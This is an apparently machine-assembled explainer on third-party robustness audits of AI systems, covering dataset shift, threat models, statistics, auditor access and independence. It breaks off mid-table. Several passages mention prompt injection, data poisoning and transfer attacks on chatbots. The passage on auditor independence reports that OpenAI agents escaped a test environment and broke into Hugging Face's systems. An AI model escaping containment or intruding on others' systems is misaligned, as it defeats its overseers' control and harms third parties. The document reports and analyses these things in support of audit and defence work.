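# Third-party robustness audits of AI systems: testing for dataset shift and attack, and choosing mitigations

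## What a third-party robustness audit is

In a third-party robustness audit, people who neither built nor run an AI system examine whether it still performs acceptably when its data change or when someone tries to manipulate it. They then recommend mitigations, which can be changes to the data, the model, the surrounding software or its users' procedures. The practice draws on statisticians' long-standing work on how models perform on data unlike their training data, and on the work of security testers, who have long attacked software at its owner's request.

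Companies already sell such audits. In September 2023, the UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques published a case study from Holistic AI, which offers AI governance software and audits. For robustness, the firm proposes to examine how well a system handles dataset shifts and adversarial threats, and to suggest custom mitigations for both. The case study is the firm's own account of its service and includes no audit results.

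### The service as firms sell it

Holistic AI divides the work into four stages. In the first, triage, its staff and the client document the system and give it a risk level based on where the client uses it, what type of AI it contains, and its inputs and outputs. The second stage, assessment, covers one or more of five kinds of risk: bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability. The client chooses which ones to cover and how deeply. A system has an efficacy problem if it does its intended job badly, and a robustness problem if it fails "in response to changes or attacks".

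In the mitigation stage, the firm recommends ways to lower the risk it has found, through technical measures or changes to governance, accountability or documentation. The last stage, assurance, is a declaration that the system conforms to standards, practices or regulations chosen beforehand. The firm also gives conditional assurance while mitigations for higher-risk processes are still outstanding, so anyone shown a declaration should ask what was unfinished when the auditor signed it. Selling all four stages together is also awkward, because the firm that recommends a mitigation later judges whether it was good enough.

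A more recent description, Holistic AI's *What is a Robustness Assessment?*, divides the robustness work into three parts, each requiring something different from the client.

- The qualitative part is a set of structured questions for the client's staff. Have they studied how changes in input affect output? What do they do about drifting data? Have they tried the system under stress, and would their monitoring notice if performance fell?
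- For the quantitative part the client hands over a dataset and the trained model. The firm adds noise to the inputs, alters features or simulates edge cases, and measures how much performance changes.
- Red teaming, meaning attack by testers who play the adversary, is for systems that generate language, such as chatbots and AI agents. The firm's platform runs scripted attack scenarios against the live system to see whether it can be talked out of its safety policies.

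This division leaves a gap for a buyer whose system only classifies or scores. Suppose an online lender has a fraud-screening model that reads 50,000 applications a month, 500 of them fraudulent. The model writes no text, so the red-team part as described does not cover it. The quantitative part does, but random noise and edge cases are poor substitutes for a fraudster who rewrites an application until it passes. The lender would have to specifically request a test of that kind of attack.

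Trail of Bits, a security firm, assesses the whole machine-learning pipeline: software libraries such as PyTorch, the process by which engineers build and release new versions, the provenance of the data, and the hardware. It offers threat modelling, which sets out who might attack and how, and analysis of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The firm aims to find the root causes of weaknesses instead of working through a checklist. Most of its services concern the routes by which an attacker could reach the data, the model or the machines. Dataset shift gets less attention and is covered through the analysis of the operational design domain.

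Two clients who each order a "robustness audit" could therefore receive different studies, one mostly of the model and its governance and the other mostly of the model's exposure to attack.

### Robustness and dataset shift

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability of a system containing AI to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. No system is robust to everything, and good results under one kind of change are not evidence of robustness to another. For example, an image classifier that copes with blur may still fail in fog. Auditors therefore work from a robustness claim, a statement that a named system keeps a stated level of performance under stated conditions. Each claim has an acceptance criterion, which is the result, fixed before testing,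 that will count as meeting the claim.

Many of the conditions in such claims are forms of dataset shift, a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it meets in use. The usual way to sort these differences starts from the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x together with its correct answer y. For the invented lender, x is everything on the application and y is whether the application is fraudulent. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

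P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

The first form combines how common each input is with how likely each answer is for that input. The second combines how common each answer is with what inputs look like for that answer. Each kind of shift changes one of these factors.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Suppose a phone app that identifies dog breeds was trained on photographs taken in daylight, and people start using it on evening walks. The relation between picture and breed has not changed, since a beagle photographed at dusk is still a beagle. But the app may fail because it was trained on few dark pictures.

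Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. It happens when flu season arrives, for example, because flu causes the same symptoms in January as in July but many more people have it. Suppose fever with a cough appears in 60% of patients with flu and 6% of patients without it. If 20 of 1,000 patients have flu in July, about 71 will show the symptoms, and 12 of those 71 (17%) will have flu. If 200 of 1,000 have flu in January, 168 will show the symptoms, and 120 of them (71%) will have flu. A doctor who learned from the July patients how often these symptoms mean flu would badly underestimate the chance of flu in January, and so would a model that outputs probabilities and was trained on the July patients.

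Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. A loaf of bread at £1.50 was expensive in 1995 and is cheap today. Someone who learned in 1995 what counts as expensive would now be wrong about nearly every loaf in the shop.

The flu example shows that the categories overlap, since label shift also changes P(y | x). Under label shift, the new label frequencies fully account for that change, so anyone who knows them can calculate a correction. Under concept shift they do not, and the new relation can be learned only from fresh examples with correct answers. Real changes also tend to involve more than one kind of shift. If the invented lender advertises to students, the mix of applicants changes, and probably the share of fraud among them too.

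### Deliberate manipulation

Shift happens to a system without anyone intending it to fail. An attacker chooses the input because it makes the system fail, and this alters what an auditor has to measure. Write f for the model and ℓ for the penalty when its answer is wrong. Under shift, the quantity of interest is an average over the new data, whose distribution can be called Q:

average over (x, y) from Q of ℓ(f(x), y)

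Under attack it becomes an average of worst cases:

average over (x, y) of the maximum, over all x′ in A(x), of ℓ(f(x′), y)

Here A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can produce. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. A(x) depends on the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. For example, a fraudster applying for a loan can invent a new employer more easily than they can acquire a ten-year-old bank account.

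The two formulas require different kinds of evidence. An auditor can estimate the first, with a margin of error, from a decent sample of new data. The second contains a maximum over a set that is usually far too large to search in full. Testers can therefore prove a weakness by finding an input that makes the model fail, but failing to find one does not prove the model is secure, because a more patient attacker may still succeed.

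Systems built on language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect the model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Attackers can also tamper with training data, or with components the developer took from outside sources, long before the system is released.

In practice, shift and attack overlap. If fraudsters learn which applications the invented lender's model approves and adjust their own, each application is a small attack. Together, these applications look like dataset shift to an analyst looking at monthly totals.

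### How an audit differs from a test

A robustness test applies a defined change to a system's inputs or conditions and records what happens. Owotogbe and colleagues describe an audit more broadly, as a judgment of whether the available evidence supports a particular robustness claim, within a stated scope and against stated criteria. That evidence includes test results and can also include logs, monitoring records, documentation and the data. How much of it an auditor sees depends on the access the client grants.

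The distinction matters for the invented lender. Suppose its developers present a test in which the model classified 99% of last month's applications correctly. That figure may be accurate, but a model that labelled every application legitimate would also have scored 99%, with 49,500 of 50,000 correct, and would have caught no fraud. Rerunning the test would reveal no error. An auditor who started from the claim that the model catches fraud would notice that the test doesn't show whether it does.

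Other questions of this sort are whether the developers tested the version now in use and whether they fixed the acceptance criterion before they saw the result. A test of the model alone also leaves out the software around it. A stable fraud model can make bad decisions if a data supplier changes the format of a field, so Owotogbe and colleagues argue that evidence about a model is not enough to show that the deployed system is robust. They add that an audit's conclusion holds only while the conditions behind it do, so a change in the model, data or threat can make an old audit worthless.

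### What auditors are supposed to cover

Owotogbe and colleagues searched the literature and found no existing list of what a robustness audit should include, so they wrote one. Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts of 2,890 records published between January 2019 and February 2026, read 606 papers in full, and kept 74 that met their criteria for relevance and quality. From these papers, the team derived 43 requirements in 16 categories. Most concern the audit work itself, including the quality of the test data, the stresses applied to the model, the logs, the monitoring after release, and the report. Others concern people, such as the requirement that an independent reviewer should take part.

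The team then asked practitioners to rate all 43 requirements on a five-point scale, and received 128 usable responses between 8 July and 15 August 2026. Of the ratings, 81.2% were favourable ("agree" or "strongly agree"). The team called a requirement strongly supported if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of its ratings were favourable, and 41 of the 43 passed. Agreement was highest (88%) for the requirement that audit tools and procedures fit the client's existing infrastructure, and lowest (72%) for deciding whom to involve according to their exposure to failures.

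Respondents' written comments are arguably more informative than their scores. Two people pointed out that the list ignored models, data and services supplied by other companies, which an auditor often cannot inspect. The team added a 44th requirement to cover them after the survey, so the 81.2% does not include it. Another respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering", and several insisted that having a defence in place proves nothing until someone has checked that it works. One item in the table of ratings has auditors "apply" training-time mitigations, and it received the second-lowest agreement, 73%. In the final list, auditors assess whether such mitigations reduce the risk.

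The survey provides only limited evidence. The team invited 1,720 people and 143 (8.3%) replied, and people who care about robustness auditing were presumably more likely to answer. Of the 128 people in the final sample, about 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, 57% were between 18 and 24 years old, and only 42 reported having taken part in robustness auditing or assessment specifically. Many of the items are also hard to disagree with, such as a proposal to check data quality, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages favourable answers. Deloitte, which sells audit services, partly funded the project, though the team states that the firm had no role in the design or analysis.

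The literature review probably excluded a good deal of technical work on shift and attack, because its database search strings required words such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey" to keep the number of results manageable.

Most important, nobody has yet used the 44 requirements in a real audit. There is no evidence that following them helps auditors find more failures, or that two auditors using them would reach the same conclusion about the same system. The list is still a reasonable guide to what an audit should cover, and a client could use it to evaluate an audit proposal.

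### Why organisations commission them

The most often cited legal reason for an audit is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. As Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, high-risk systems must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattack, and must perform consistently on all three. Providers who breach their obligations risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

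These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the use cases listed in the Act's Annex III, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* reports that the standards and guidance companies needed to comply had lagged behind the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties themselves are unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

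Whether a provider needs an outside assessor depends on how its system came to be classed as high-risk. A system is high-risk under Annex I only if product law already requires a third-party assessment. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* explains that a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products, must carry out this assessment before the product reaches the market. For Annex III systems, Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 mostly lets providers assess their own systems. Biometric systems are the exception, but even their providers may do without a notified body if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Annex III includes credit scoring but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the invented lender's model would probably fall outside Article 15.

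Some laws require independent audits, but not of robustness. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses two. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools for bias. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits of how they manage systemic risks, with the emphasis on procedures. Neither law would lead a lender to have its fraud model tested against dataset shift or attack. For most systems, then, an outside robustness audit is voluntary.

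Technical standards might give auditors common criteria, but the European ones are late. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

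The standard on robustness is among the furthest behind. In May 2025 the committee began a joint text on accuracy and robustness, which DIN, the German standards body, listed as Part 2 of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy has since become Part 4 and robustness Part 5. DIN dates the Part 5 project from 4 August 2026 and lists no draft for it. Work on deliberate attacks is further along. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems that includes measures against AI-specific weaknesses, was open for public comment from May to July 2026.

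To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided they may publish the delayed AI standards without a final vote if the public consultation goes well. They would then leave comments from the consultation for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first editions may therefore leave known objections unaddressed.

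More standards are available internationally. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks as published. Judging by its title, the series covers only neural networks, but many fraud models are collections of decision trees. A broader series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, is still in development. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, so it covers audits of an organisation's procedures, not of its model's robustness. An auditor examining the invented lender's model in late 2026 will mostly have to agree the criteria with the client, because no finished European standard supplies them.

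Customers are the remaining source of demand. A company that buys an AI service usually cannot inspect the model, and an outside report is one of the few things it can ask for. Holistic AI advertises its audits as a way to "build customer trust", but it has an interest in saying so, and it gives no figures on how often customers ask for audits. Customers can also require an audit by contract when the law does not. For example, a bank that buys loans from the invented lender could make an independent audit of the fraud model a condition of the purchase, even though Annex III leaves that model out.

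## Agreeing on the claim, the access and the auditor's independence

A bank that makes an audit a condition of buying the invented lender's loans still has to decide what the auditor should check. Suppose its contract requires the fraud model to "perform consistently", a phrase that also appears in Article 15 of the AI Act. Nobody can test that requirement, because the bank hasn't specified which applications it covers, how to measure performance, or how large a drop would be too large. If the parties leave these questions until the results are in, each will prefer the answers that suit it. Much of an audit's value therefore depends on what the parties agree before testing starts.

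### From a vague aim to a testable claim

The invented lender's model scores each of the 50,000 monthly applications. The lender flags every application that scores above a threshold, and staff check the flagged ones by hand. The lender claims that the model catches at least 80% of frauds when the threshold is set to flag 3% of legitimate applications.

In a typical month, a model that only just met this claim would catch 400 of the 500 frauds (80%). It would also flag 1,485 of the 49,500 legitimate applications (3%), so nearly four in five of the applications that staff check would be legitimate. Recall, the share of frauds caught, means little without the rate of false alarms, because lowering the threshold catches more frauds and flagging every application would catch them all.

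Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to define the system's boundary, the disturbances and failures they will consider, the setting in which people use the system, and any exclusions, with reasons. They also want a description of the intended use that covers how much the system decides by itself. For the invented lender, the agreement might look like this:

| Part of the claim | What the parties write down |
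|---|---|
| System and version | The model in use on the day the audit starts, the software that prepares its inputs, and the threshold |
| Intended use | Screening online loan applications, with staff checking every flagged one |
| Conditions | Applications as they arrive now, plus the shifts and attacks that the parties list |
| Measure | Recall, with the threshold set to flag 3% of legitimate applications |
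| Acceptance criterion | At least 80%, with an agreed rule for sampling error |
| Exclusions | Fraud by the lender's own staff |
| Outside components | Credit records and identity checks that the lender buys from other companies |

Some of these entries involve choices that can change the result. If the lender never moves its threshold, a change in the applicants could raise the share of legitimate applications it flags from 3% to 5%, and recall might rise simply because the model flags more of everything. If the lender resets the threshold every month, false alarms stay at 3% and any loss of quality lowers recall. The parties have to choose one of these arrangements and agree when to count the frauds. The lender learns of many missed frauds only when the borrower stops paying, so recall will look better if they count after one month than after six.

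Every claim needs exclusions because nobody can test everything, but excluding risks is also the easiest way to pass an audit. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Desai (2026) warns that when major risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that New York City's law requiring audits of hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

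The lender cannot grant access to a credit bureau's systems, but an auditor can still simulate a late, missing or altered credit record and observe what the lender's model does with it. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to state how limited access to such outside components restricts their conclusion. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that an auditor may need access from several companies when one company builds its application on another's model.

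### Describing the attacker

A claim about deliberate attack also needs a threat model, which limits the claim by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, budget and means of changing the input. Without one, a claim such as "secure against fraudsters" has no limit, since a fraudster with enough money could bribe the lender's staff.

The attacker's goal determines what testers count as a success. A lone fraudster wants one loan approved, so one success in 50 attempts may be enough. An organised group needs a steady share of its applications to pass. A competitor might want the lender to flag honest customers, and a test of recall wouldn't detect that failure.

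Attackers may know almost nothing about the model, have a complete copy of it, or be somewhere in between. Anyone who applies to the invented lender can see what the form asks for and whether the loan is approved. A former employee may also know which answers affect the decision most. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, because attackers can build a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try the same inputs on the real system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading chatbots of 2023, worked this way.

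The applicant can invent an income and an address as well as an employer at no cost, but cannot edit their repayment history at the credit bureau. Fraudsters may also have access to the model's future training data. If a group takes out small loans and repays them for a year, the next version of the model may learn that applications like theirs are safe. A tester who only alters finished applications would not find this weakness.

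The attacker's budget covers money, time and the number of attempts. An attacker can learn something about the model from each application, so the parties should agree on how many the attacker can submit before the lender notices and blocks them.

The invented lender's threat model might describe a fraudster who wants one loan, knows the form and the outcomes of earlier applications, can change anything the applicant types, and can make a fixed number of attempts. The insider and the group that patiently repays small loans would each need a separate threat model or an explicit exclusion.

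Clients have a reason to prefer a threat model that assumes a weak attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, lists overconfidence about attackers' limitations among the common flaws in safety arguments, since simple techniques sometimes bypass a safeguard. An auditor can guard against this by asking the lender's fraud investigators what methods past fraudsters used and refusing any threat model that excludes them.

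### Who has to prove what

Suppose the auditor draws a random sample of 100 frauds and the model catches 84. That is above 80%, but another sample of 100 might have given 78 or 89. The auditor needs a range of recall figures that fit the result, and a common choice is the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

lower and upper limits = [ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

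In this formula, n is the number of frauds in the sample and p̂ is the share of them that the model caught. The multiplier z depends on the chosen confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. If auditors drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. The minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign gives the upper one.

Under the square root, p̂(1 − p̂)/n measures how much the result varies from sample to sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The terms containing z² matter mostly in small samples, where they pull the interval towards 50% and keep it from being too narrow. For example, if a model catches all 10 frauds in a sample, the simpler formula p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ) gives a range of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%.

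If the model catches 84 of 100 frauds, the interval runs from 75.6% to 89.9%, so the auditor cannot rule out a true recall of 77%. Whether the lender has met its claim then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under a "not shown to fail" rule, the lender passes unless the whole interval lies below 80%. Under a "shown to pass" rule, it passes only if the whole interval lies at or above 80%. The table gives the number of frauds the model has to catch for each verdict.

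| Frauds in the sample | Shown to fail | Undecided | Shown to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 or fewer | 35 to 45 | 46 or more |
| 100 | 72 or fewer | 73 to 87 | 88 or more |
| 500 | 382 or fewer | 383 to 417 | 418 or more |
| 2,000 | 1,564 or fewer | 1,565 to 1,635 | 1,636 or more |

Under the "not shown to fail" rule, a lender with a poor model benefits from handing over as little data as possible. With only 50 frauds in the sample, the claim would stand even if the model caught just 35 of them, or 70%. The Frontier Model Forum lists the error behind this rule as "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence". The "shown to pass" rule gives the lender a reason to supply more data.

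But the stricter rule can fail a model whose claim is true. A model that really catches 85% of frauds would catch at least 88 in a test of 100 only about one time in four. With 500 frauds, it would pass more than four times in five. The parties should therefore choose the sample size along with the rule, and agree whether an undecided result means collecting more data or reporting that the claim remains unproven.

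Frauds are scarce, so a random sample of 5,000 of the invented lender's applications would contain only about 50 of them. A full month's 49,500 legitimate applications, however, would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 0.15 percentage points. The formula also assumes that the frauds are independent. If one gang submitted 40 of the 100 with the same invented employer, the sample contains much less information than 100 independent frauds would, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

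Attackers don't choose inputs at random, so a random sample doesn't show how well a system resists them. If testers try 100 attacks and all fail, the Wilson interval for the success rate has an upper limit of 3.7%, but that figure applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those 100. The parties can instead agree on a bounded criterion, such as a maximum success rate for named methods within a fixed number of attempts. An auditor can show that a system meets such a criterion, but this doesn't establish that the system is secure.

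### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the auditor can only put inputs into a system and look at the outputs, from white-box access, which lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings. They add outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

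With black-box access, an auditor can demonstrate a failure but cannot rule failures out. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without further assumptions. The Wilson interval, for example, assumes random sampling, so it supports conclusions about average performance but not about performance under attack. A black-box auditor also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the invented lender uses hand-written rules to screen out some applications before they reach the model, the auditor won't know whether the rules or the model caught a particular fraud.

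*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce evidence about how the system being audited behaves, work with any kind of model, and create fewer risks for the developer than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because neither claims that black-box access is enough for every purpose.

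White-box access mainly strengthens conclusions about attack. With a neural network, it lets testers calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of the input affects the output, and use it to search for inputs that cause a failure. Black-box testers have to guess, or estimate the gradient from thousands of queries. An unsuccessful attack is therefore better evidence of robustness if the testers had white-box access. A fraud model made of decision trees has no useful gradient, but an auditor who can read the trees can see exactly which answers move an application below the threshold. White-box access can also help to explain a failure, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

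Outside-the-box access lets an auditor judge the developer's evidence and trace failures to their source. It can reveal that test cases leaked into the training data or that the developer chose the acceptance criterion after seeing the results. The invented lender's auditor needs it to measure recall, because only the lender has records of which past applications turned out to be fraudulent. Measuring dataset shift also requires the training data, or at least a good description of it, to compare with current applications.

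In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the benefit of greater access with that of more data and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With the larger auditing networks, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing further into the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contain the information needed to calculate this gap. Recall is also an average of outputs, which suggests that the invented lender's auditor should ask for more known frauds before asking for the model's internals.

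The second task gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on how well they separated honest answers from manipulated ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, and seeing the hidden layers nearest the output and nearest the input added another 0.06 and 0.05 respectively.

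These experiments used artificial classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures won't carry over to a real fraud model, though the contrast between the tasks probably will. An auditor can learn a lot from queries and data if they trust the client to run the real model honestly. Otherwise, they will need to see inside or control the machine that runs the model.

A third task, detecting lies told by four large language models, gives a reason to be cautious about setting one access rule for every system. With only the text of the replies, the auditors scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Access to one hidden layer added 0.13 on average, and access to deeper layers added almost nothing. But even with full access and the most data, the auditor scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds.

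### Giving auditors access safely

Developers often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for companies that would have to open their models, recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting model weights and training data. Casper and colleagues, three of whom worked at Apollo Research, a firm that evaluates AI models, argue that developers can manage the risk. Auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

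*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds the options of giving auditors monitored laptops and dividing the work so that no single auditor sees everything. A monitored laptop on the premises and a confidentiality agreement would probably be enough for the invented lender, whose applications contain personal data.

Auditors also need to keep their test cases secret. If the developer sees them, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next result will be worthless. Trask, Messing and colleagues tested a way to protect both sides in *Double Blind Evals* (2026). They used a secure enclave, a computing environment where the hardware encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both parties check this fingerprint and approve the code before they send in the model and the test cases. The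 evaluator then receives summary scores. In the pilot, evaluators ran private safety prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google the prompts.

That is a considerable advance on a 2024 trial, which used five rows of test data and GPT-2, a model that was already obsolete. Some trust is still necessary. Trask and colleagues state that the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. In the pilot, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. Summary scores are also of limited use to an auditor who has to find out why a system failed.

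Enclaves may also help when a client changes the model after an audit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the audit in protected hardware and publishes a signed result in a public registry, so users can check that they are using the model the auditor tested. The prototype worked with Llama 3.1, whose weights are public.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

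Good access is of little use if the auditor has a reason not to find anything. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers may have done excellent work, but the company under investigation had considerable control over what they could find and publish.

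In most voluntary audits, the client chooses the auditor, pays them and decides whether to hire them again next year. An auditor who needs the repeat business has a reason to accept a weak threat model or leave out an awkward finding. Having someone else choose the auditor can reduce this pressure. For example, the bank that buys the invented lender's loans could appoint the auditor and have the lender pay. The bank loses money if the model misses fraud, so it has a reason to pick a strict auditor.

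A second conflict arises if the auditor also sells the remedy, as Holistic AI does. Such a firm may exaggerate a problem to sell the fix, and it will later have to judge its own work. Desai argues that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it is assessing. Using one firm for both jobs has a practical advantage, because the people who found a failure already understand it, while a new firm would have to learn the system from the beginning. A reasonable compromise is to let the auditor recommend mitigations but have a different firm either build them or do the retest.

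Financial auditing offers a precedent. Casper and colleagues point to the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which includes rules on auditors' independence, and to the board with which audit firms must register. By contrast, the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside assessment but, according to Desai, does not define independence.

Finally, the contract should settle who may publish the result. A client who can suppress a bad report can keep ordering audits until one comes out well. Something similar has happened with public chatbot rankings. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one leading lab privately tested 27 variants of its model and then published the best score. Suppose the invented lender's model catches exactly 80% of frauds. Each audit on a fresh sample then has roughly a 2.5% chance of ending in "shown to pass", but the chance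 of at least one such verdict in ten audits is about 22%. The bank can prevent this by requiring the lender to register each audit before testing begins and to disclose every verdict. The lender may fairly ask the auditor to keep working attacks confidential, since publishing them would help fraudsters.

### A market in accredited auditors

Some people want to replace this bargaining with a regulated market. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, has proposed one version, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar one in 2023. Scholl, a critic, summarises the common idea in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check them. Developers who join would have to obtain a certificate from one of these organisations and would receive partial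 protection from lawsuits in return. An organisation could lose its licence if its clients fell short of the outcomes.

Supporters expect competition to produce better tests than a government department could, and they want to keep technical findings separate from politics. Desai makes a related case for having an outside body accredit auditors for competence and impartiality, requiring auditors to disclose commercial ties, and having their work independently reviewed. Both sets of supporters have something to gain. Anthropic is one of the companies these auditors would assess, and a scheme of this kind would limit developers' liability. Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if customers insisted on them.

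Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies that the US has already tried something similar with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and paid government-certified agencies to rate the packages. If one agency hesitated to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that held out would have lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for bad ratings were years away and too small to threaten its survival. Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to behave the same way, doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and price.

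A bad audit can ruin the auditor, but that risk doesn't guarantee independence. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had audited. Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left, and that an accountant of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Accreditation doesn't guarantee independence either. It can exclude incompetent auditors, but the rating agencies had government certification too, and clients could still choose among them.

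Random assignment is a more direct remedy because it stops clients from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. That loss may be acceptable, since auditors competing for clients who want an easy pass have little reason to invent harder tests.

Another reply is to let the people who bear the losses choose the auditor. Scholl doubts that this would work for AI in general, because some buyers would welcome a lenient auditor and much of the harm could fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The objection is weaker for the invented lender, because the bank pays for most of the frauds that the model misses. It is stronger for false alarms, which mainly harm honest applicants, who wait longer for a loan and have no say in choosing the auditor.

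## Measuring dataset shift in a deployed system

Once the parties have agreed on a claim, the auditor can test it under its simplest condition, which is current applications. For the invented lender, this means checking whether the fraud model still catches at least 80% of frauds when it flags 3% of legitimate applications. The auditor could count how many recent frauds the model caught, but the lender doesn't discover many of its frauds for months. Auditors therefore start with the applications and the model's scores, which are available immediately. They choose a reference period, compare recent inputs and outputs with those from that period, and then measure performance on the most recent cases for which the lender knows the correct answer.

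### Choosing a reference period

The reference data should come from a time when the model worked. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses either test data that the developers kept out of training or data from an earlier period when performance was acceptable. The correct answers are available for both. The training data are a poor choice because a model is usually more confident about examples it has already learned from, so its scores would seem to have changed even if the applicants had not.

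Comparing current data with last month's is convenient but can hide a slow change. If the share of applicants with high incomes grows by two percentage points a month, each month looks much like the one before, but the share grows by 24 points in a year. Comparing December with July can make a seasonal change look like a lasting one, since people may borrow differently before Christmas every year. For the invented lender, the auditor could use the test data from the model's release, when recall was 82%, and add the same month of the previous year as a check for seasonal effects. The parties should agree on the reference data before anyone sees the results, so that the lender can't pick the month that most resembles the present one.

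The auditor should also compare the data as the model receives them, after the lender's software has filled in missing values and converted formats. A fault in that software changes the model's inputs even if the applicants have not changed.

### Comparing inputs one at a time

Lenders often measure change with the population stability index (PSI). The auditor divides an input, such as income, into bands and compares each band's share of applications in the two periods:

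PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The two factors are both positive for a band that has grown and both negative for one that has shrunk, so their product is positive and any change raises the index. Suppose the hypothetical lender's applicants were split equally among four income bands at release, and that people with higher incomes now make up a larger share of applicants.

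| Income band | Share at release | Share now | Difference | ln(now ÷ release) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
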